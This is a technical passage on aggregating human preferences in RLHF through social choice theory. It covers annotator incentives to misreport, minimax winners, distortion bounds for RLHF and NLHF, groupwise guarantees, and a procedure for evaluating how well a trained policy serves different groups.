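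In one version, called random dictatorship, a response's probability equals its share of the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match this lottery's expected reward for every annotator, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

They also show that ordinary pooled RLHF is close to a random dictatorship if the policy answers with the probabilities that the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts. Annotators who always pick the response they value more then have nothing to gain by lying, but those who sometimes pick the other one can gain by suppressing those choices. Developers usually train the policy to favour high-scoring responses much more strongly than the annotators do, which the result doesn't cover.

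Pooled RLHF then acts more like the Borda rule, which can give annotators an incentive to misreport (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). In the earlier table of three responses, B had the highest Borda score even though 60% of people liked A best. If just over a sixth of that 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first. The average reward would then rise from 2.8 to 6.0, so misreporting doesn't always make the outcome worse.

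Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the price of strategyproofness from human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare in each case. The loss can be almost total in theory, when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, but that pattern did not appear in these data. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the language-model data were worse off under random dictatorship than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The calculations assumed everyone answered honestly, so they don't show whether people would lie.

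### Manipulating a minimax winner

According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), minimax winners avoid some of the manipulation that affects deterministic voting rules. In *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, Brandt (2023) points out that choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof when the number of voters is odd and a Condorcet winner always exists, even after someone lies. Anyone who prefers another option B to the winner A already ranks B above A, so lying can't help B beat A.

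A group can still gain by misreporting its preferences to create a cycle. Suppose 30% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats both B and C, so the minimax winner always outputs A. If the 45% group claims to rank them B, C, A, then C appears to beat A by 70% to 30%. The minimax winner now outputs A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. The group gains unless it likes A nearly as much as B.

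Making the rule strategyproof would weaken its guarantee of choosing a Condorcet winner. Brandt and Lederer (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, prove that with $N$ responses, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above $2/N$, or 20% for ten responses. The conflict remains under a weaker definition of strategyproofness. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, count a lie as successful only if the new lottery is more likely than not to return a response the liar prefers to the original lottery's. With four or more responses, a rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists still cannot be both efficient and strategyproof in this sense.

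### How realistic is the threat?

Most of these lies, such as feigning dislike of a feature or creating a cycle, require an annotator to know the competing responses, the other annotators' preferences and how the developer combines those preferences. Paid contractors rarely know any of this and usually gain little from the model's behaviour. Exaggeration is easier because an annotator only has to pick the side they favour every time.

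Organised groups are a more plausible threat, especially if developers collect feedback from the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most research on annotators' incentives assumes contracted professionals, while its own method filters and weights data from unvetted users. Strategyproofness gives less protection against groups because it only ensures that no annotator can gain by misreporting on their own. Suppose one annotator badly wants more humour, another badly wants more citations, each mildly dislikes the other's request, and a third opposes both. Under the median rule, both requests fail by two to one. If the first two annotators agree to support each other's requests, both requests pass and both annotators gain.

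Another option is to pay annotators to report truthfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who give feedback repeatedly, and aims to make honesty the best way to earn money or keep influence. Such a scheme may not deter someone who cares more about a particular outcome than about money or continued influence.

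Annotators may also give false labels without any strategic motive. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without a settled opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Better incentives would not fix labels from people who have no preference to report.

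To measure strategic misreporting, developers could tell a random half of the annotators that their labels will shape a model they will use themselves, and have everyone label the same pairs. If the informed half chose one side much more consistently, some of them might be exaggerating, or they might just be paying more attention. Telling some of the informed annotators that the developer will use a median instead of a mean would help separate the two explanations, since annotators gain less from exaggerating under a median.

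## Judging whom the trained policy serves

Even with honest annotators and unlimited data, a policy can meet its training objective and still serve some people badly. Developers therefore have to measure how well it serves different people. The theory gives some idea of where problems are likely.

### Does a minimax winner protect minorities?

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, because its policy, the minimax winner, may spread probability over several responses where RLHF would produce only one. Their second main result is that, if no two responses tie and the weight on the KL penalty is close to zero, the policy does this if and only if there is no Condorcet winner.

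The minimax winner always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. Conversely, a policy that always gives the same response can be a minimax winner only if no other response beats that one, which makes it a Condorcet winner when there are no ties. A mixed minimax winner must use at least three responses, because if it used only two, the one preferred to the other would beat the mixture.

A preference cycle does not guarantee a mixed policy. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, by 53–47, 52–48 and 51–49, so the policy always gives the fourth.

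This condition does little to protect minorities. Suppose 51% of people like response A best and the other 49% like it least. A beats every rival by 51 to 49, so the policy always answers A, just as it would if everyone agreed. If 2% of people switched from liking A best to liking it least, the policy would never answer A.

A KL penalty softens the jump, but only by keeping the policy close to the reference model. With two responses and a 51–49 split in favour of A, NLHF multiplies the reference model's odds of answering A by $e^{0.01/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the probability of A from 50% to 52.5%, or from 90% to 91%. At $\beta = 0.008$, the value in Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, NLHF raises it from 50% to 78%, and RLHF raises it from 50% to 99%. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify seemingly minor errors in the reward model, and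 here it magnifies a narrow majority in the same way.

Condorcet winners become rare as the list of responses grows. For $m$ annotators and $n$ responses under the Luce model with bounded weights, Liu and colleagues show that the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks as

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For three annotators this is $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the probability takes about four times as many responses. For any even number of annotators it is $1/n$. Sauermann had proved the rate in 2022 for odd panels if every ranking is equally likely. The new proof allows unequal weights, and the probability still goes to zero if some annotators rank the responses however they like, as long as more than $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ follow the model.

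The theorem, however, is about very long lists of responses. For three annotators with equal weights, the explicit upper bound on the probability of a Condorcet winner stays above 1 until there are about $10^{30}$ responses. With four responses, the true probability is 8/9. As with the cycle theorem, the result comes from sampling noise in a small panel, because in the full population the response with the largest weight beats all the others.

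Even a mixed policy may leave out the responses a minority prefers. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the responses divide into ranked layers. Each layer is a single response or a cycle, and every response in a higher layer beats every response in a lower one. Social choice theorists call the top layer the Smith set. The minimax winner uses only responses from this set, though it may not use all of them. Using only responses from the Smith set is called Smith consistency.

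Suppose 70% of people split evenly over the three rankings of A, B and C in Condorcet's example and put a fourth response, D, last. The other 30% put D first and split evenly over the same three rankings below it. The minimax winner outputs A, B and C a third of the time each. Its outputs are diverse, but they never include D, the response that 30% of people want most.

In a 2025 follow-up, the team (Shi et al.) examines Condorcet and Smith consistency when the estimated preferences are noisy. Neither property requires the output to be proportional to people's preferences. A developer who wants a 51–49 split among people to become a 51–49 split in the output needs preference matching, where the policy's odds between any two responses equal the odds with which people prefer one to the other. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a policy proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ achieves this. If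 preferences form a cycle, usually no policy can, because the odds around the cycle would have to multiply to 1. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 80%, they multiply to 14.

### Distortion

Majorities also show little about how much people gain or lose. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

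They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows an individual Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(b\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big),$$

where $b$ measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. (The paper writes it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) At $b = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

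Comparisons measure the direction of a preference better than its strength. Suppose $b = 5$ and about 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The smaller group's preference is ten times as strong, but its choices are only four times as far from 50–50 because the logistic function flattens out. Since the larger group has four times as many users, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and the other responses tie with one another.

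If each user supplies one comparison, these data are practically coin tosses, and no method can tell which response is A, however many users take part. With a long list of responses, a method will almost always miss A and deliver an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.20. As the larger group's utility for the other responses shrinks towards zero, the ratio between the two averages approaches

$$D(b) = \frac{b/4}{\sigma(b) - \tfrac12} = \frac b2 \cdot \frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

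which is 2.53 at $b = 5$. The numerator is the slope of the preference curve where two utilities are equal, and the denominator is its average slope between a utility difference of 0 and one of 1.

No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user. If each user supplies several comparisons, the same limit applies to RLHF, NLHF and any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other response. A method that links each person's comparisons, as the clustering algorithms do, might do better.

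The minimax winner achieves this limit. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(b(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac b4\,u - \big(\sigma(b) - \tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

Let $u$ be a user's utility from the minimax winner's response and $v$ the utility from the best policy's response. The minimax winner wins at least half its comparisons against any policy, including the best one, so the left side averages at least zero. The right side must then average at least zero too, so the best policy's average utility is at most $D(b)$ times the minimax winner's. The argument also works if both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

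| Method | Distortion without a KL constraint | Distortion with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least $D(b)$, or about $b/2$ for large $b$ | At least $D(b)$ |
| NLHF | $D(b)$ | $D(b)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | Above $D(b)$, and at least about $b$ for large $b$; at most $D(b)^2$ | At least exponential in $b$; unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently |

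At $b = 5$, RLHF's distortion without a KL constraint is between 2.53 and 6.4. Gölz and colleagues suggest that $b \approx 4.6$ is realistic if people pick the worst response over the best 1% of the time, which makes the limit 2.34. The limit rises as people choose more reliably, because occasional "wrong" choices are the only sign of how strongly someone feels.

A policy with low distortion can still serve some annotators badly. In the first section's example, 90% of annotators gave response A a reward of 1 and response B 0.9, while the other 10% gave A 0 and B 1. Always answering A gives an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for always answering B. The ratio is only 1.01, but always answering A gives 10% of the annotators a reward of 0.

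### Does RLHF really have exponential distortion?

The exponential result comes from a constructed example, and a smaller version shows how it works. Let $b = 5$ again.

| Response | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

In a direct comparison, 71% choose A over B. But suppose the dataset compares A and B almost entirely with C. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2%, so the reward model ranks B above A. This ranking does no harm if the policy can answer C, but a KL constraint can make C unavailable if the reference model almost never produces it. RLHF then favours B, although A is worth more than six times as much on average. Under the same constraint, NLHF uses the direct comparison and favours A.

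The example works only if the dataset and the reference model are extremely mismatched. For RLHF with a KL penalty to produce B ten times as often as A, and C less than once in a thousand answers, the reference model must give C a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-32}$ or less, even though C appears in nearly every comparison in the dataset.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme rewards, and assume a bound $L$ on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference model. Over a range of KL strengths they call representative, the distortion grows in proportion to $bL$, up to logarithmic factors. If the reference model generates the responses people compare, RLHF's distortion is of order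 $b$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The two papers, both co-written by Nika Haghtalab, are consistent. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged that their exponential example relies on a mismatch, and they left the matched case open. The newer paper adds reward clipping and a limit on the mismatch, which together remove the exponential growth. The limit of $D(b)$ on every method still applies. The constant factor may also matter, since without clipping or a KL constraint, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as NLHF's when $b$ is large.

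The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but long texts can easily produce an extreme mismatch. Suppose the dataset contains 200-word answers from another model, which on average gives each word twice the probability that the reference model does. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a whole answer is then about 139, so a bound proportional to $bL$ guarantees very little. The real loss may be much smaller, because many different wordings have the same content. Still, collecting comparisons on the reference model's own answers is a sensible precaution for developers who use RLHF.

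### Guarantees for every group at once

A good average result across the population doesn't guarantee a good result for any particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion bound to groups, for systems that know which groups each user belongs to and can vary their answers accordingly.

If every user belonged to just one group, a developer could train a separate policy for each. But a user may be a nurse, a beginner and a Spanish speaker, and still receives only one answer. Treating every combination as its own group would split the data into as many as $2^K$ pieces for $K$ groups. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one distribution over responses for each group. In each training round, it does the following:

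1. Sample a user and combine the distributions of all the groups to which that user belongs.
2. Ask the user to compare two responses.
3. Use the answer to update those groups' distributions.

A policy's exploitability for a group is the largest average margin by which any fixed distribution over responses beats the policy among that group's members. GLHF brings exploitability close to zero or below for every group at once. If users follow individual Bradley–Terry models, the bound on each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, then approaches $D(b)$.

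The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. For example, suppose one prompt has six possible answers, there is no KL constraint, and the users fall into ten groups, the smallest with 5% of them. The explicit bound is then about 8 million users, each making one comparison, to keep the smallest group's exploitability below 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the algorithm picks pairs uniformly at random instead of concentrating on responses the policy is likely to give, the bound rises to 24 million. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may need far fewer users in practice.

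Groups whose members agree get a stronger guarantee. Suppose the best single policy for a group gives its members an average utility 0.05 below what their personal favourites would give them. At $b = 5$ and with enough data, GLHF gives the group an average utility at most 0.08 below that of the best single policy. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL constraint allows it, the distortion approaches 1.

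Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility directly from held-out ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF, so it got about 93% of the utility that its best single policy would provide under GLHF and 78% under NLHF. Choosing among four coffees is much easier than answering free-form prompts. Their other study used text (six answers to one question), but a language model generated the ratings.

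None of this helps if everyone must share one policy. Suppose each of three groups values a different response at 1 and the other two at 0. Any shared policy gives at least one group its preferred response no more than a third of the time, so that group's distortion is at least 3. This is above the 2.53 that GLHF can approach at $b = 5$ by answering the groups differently.

### An evaluation procedure

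Since no single guarantee covers everyone's interests, a developer should measure several things. A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Recruit evaluators who supplied no training data, and choose at least two ways of dividing them into groups before seeing any results.
2. Ask people in each group to compare the policy's answers with the reference model's, and report each group's win rate.
3. Ask them to rate the answers on a fixed scale, and report each group's average as well as the lowest group average.
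4. Search for the rival that beats the policy most often, and report its win rate.
5. Draw several answers to each prompt, and measure how often two of them differ in substance.
6. Repeat the group calculations under the other groupings.

With 400 independent comparisons per group, the standard error of each win rate is 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the 50 prompts in the MaxMin-RLHF test.

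The ratings are necessary because rewards fitted to comparisons do not put different groups on a common scale. One group may still use the top of the rating scale more freely than another, but describing the points on the scale in concrete terms, such as "I could act on this answer without further help", makes that less likely.

Nobody can check every possible rival to a language model's policy, but a practical search would include earlier versions of the policy, policies tailored to single groups, and one trained to beat the policy under test. The developer should choose the strongest rival using half of the comparisons and measure its win rate on the other half, because using the same comparisons for both would overstate the win rate. For example, if 20 rivals are all as good as the policy and each faces it 100 times, the rival with the highest win rate will win about 59% of its comparisons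 on average.

When choosing among several policies, the developer should also keep the full table of win rates between them. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard reduces such results to one Bradley–Terry score per language model. Gölz and colleagues point out that this scoring method has the same distortion as RLHF without a KL constraint, so the top-ranked model may be much less useful on average than another model on the list.

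A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose 60% of people value responses A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 0.7 and 1. When comparing two responses, each person picks the one they value more, and ties count as half a win. The reference model produces each response equally often. Policy 1 always answers A, the minimax winner. Policy 2 answers B 80% of the time and A and C 10% of the time each.

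| Measure | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate against the reference model | 57% | 50% |
| Win rate in the larger group | 83% | 50% |
| Win rate in the smaller group | 17% | 50% |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Worst-group value | 0 | 0.66 |
| Best rival's win rate against the policy | 50% | 59% |
| Chance that two answers differ | 0% | 34% |
| Worst-group value, grouping by region | 0.60 | 0.71 |
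| Worst-group value, larger group divided in two | 0 | 0.50 |

Policy 1 is better by overall win rate and by resistance to rivals, while Policy 2 has the higher average value and gives the smaller group far more. Policy 2 raises the average value from 0.60 to 0.74 in the larger group and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the smaller one, even though its win rates against the reference model are only 50%. Win rates undervalue compromises because people pick their favourite over a compromise even if they like it only slightly more.

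Policy 2's weakness is that it would lose 59% of the time to a policy that always answers A. This matters if users can switch to a competing product after a side-by-side comparison, but less if they just need an answer they can use. Policy 2's greater diversity has little value in itself here, because always answering B would raise the average to 0.76 and the worst-group value to 0.70.

The last two rows show how the grouping affects the results. If each region has the same 60–40 mix, grouping by region gives Policy 1 a worst-group value of 0.60 and hides the people who get nothing. Dividing the larger group can reveal a problem with Policy 2. The group's average value of 0.8 for B could come from two thirds of its members who value B at 0.95 and one third who value it at 0.5, and that third gets only 0.50 from Policy 2.

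To find groups that nobody thought of in advance, the developer can check what the 10% of evaluators who gave the lowest average ratings have in common. Some of them will be in that 10% by chance or because they rate everything harshly, so the developer should test any pattern on new evaluators before concluding that the policy fails a particular group.
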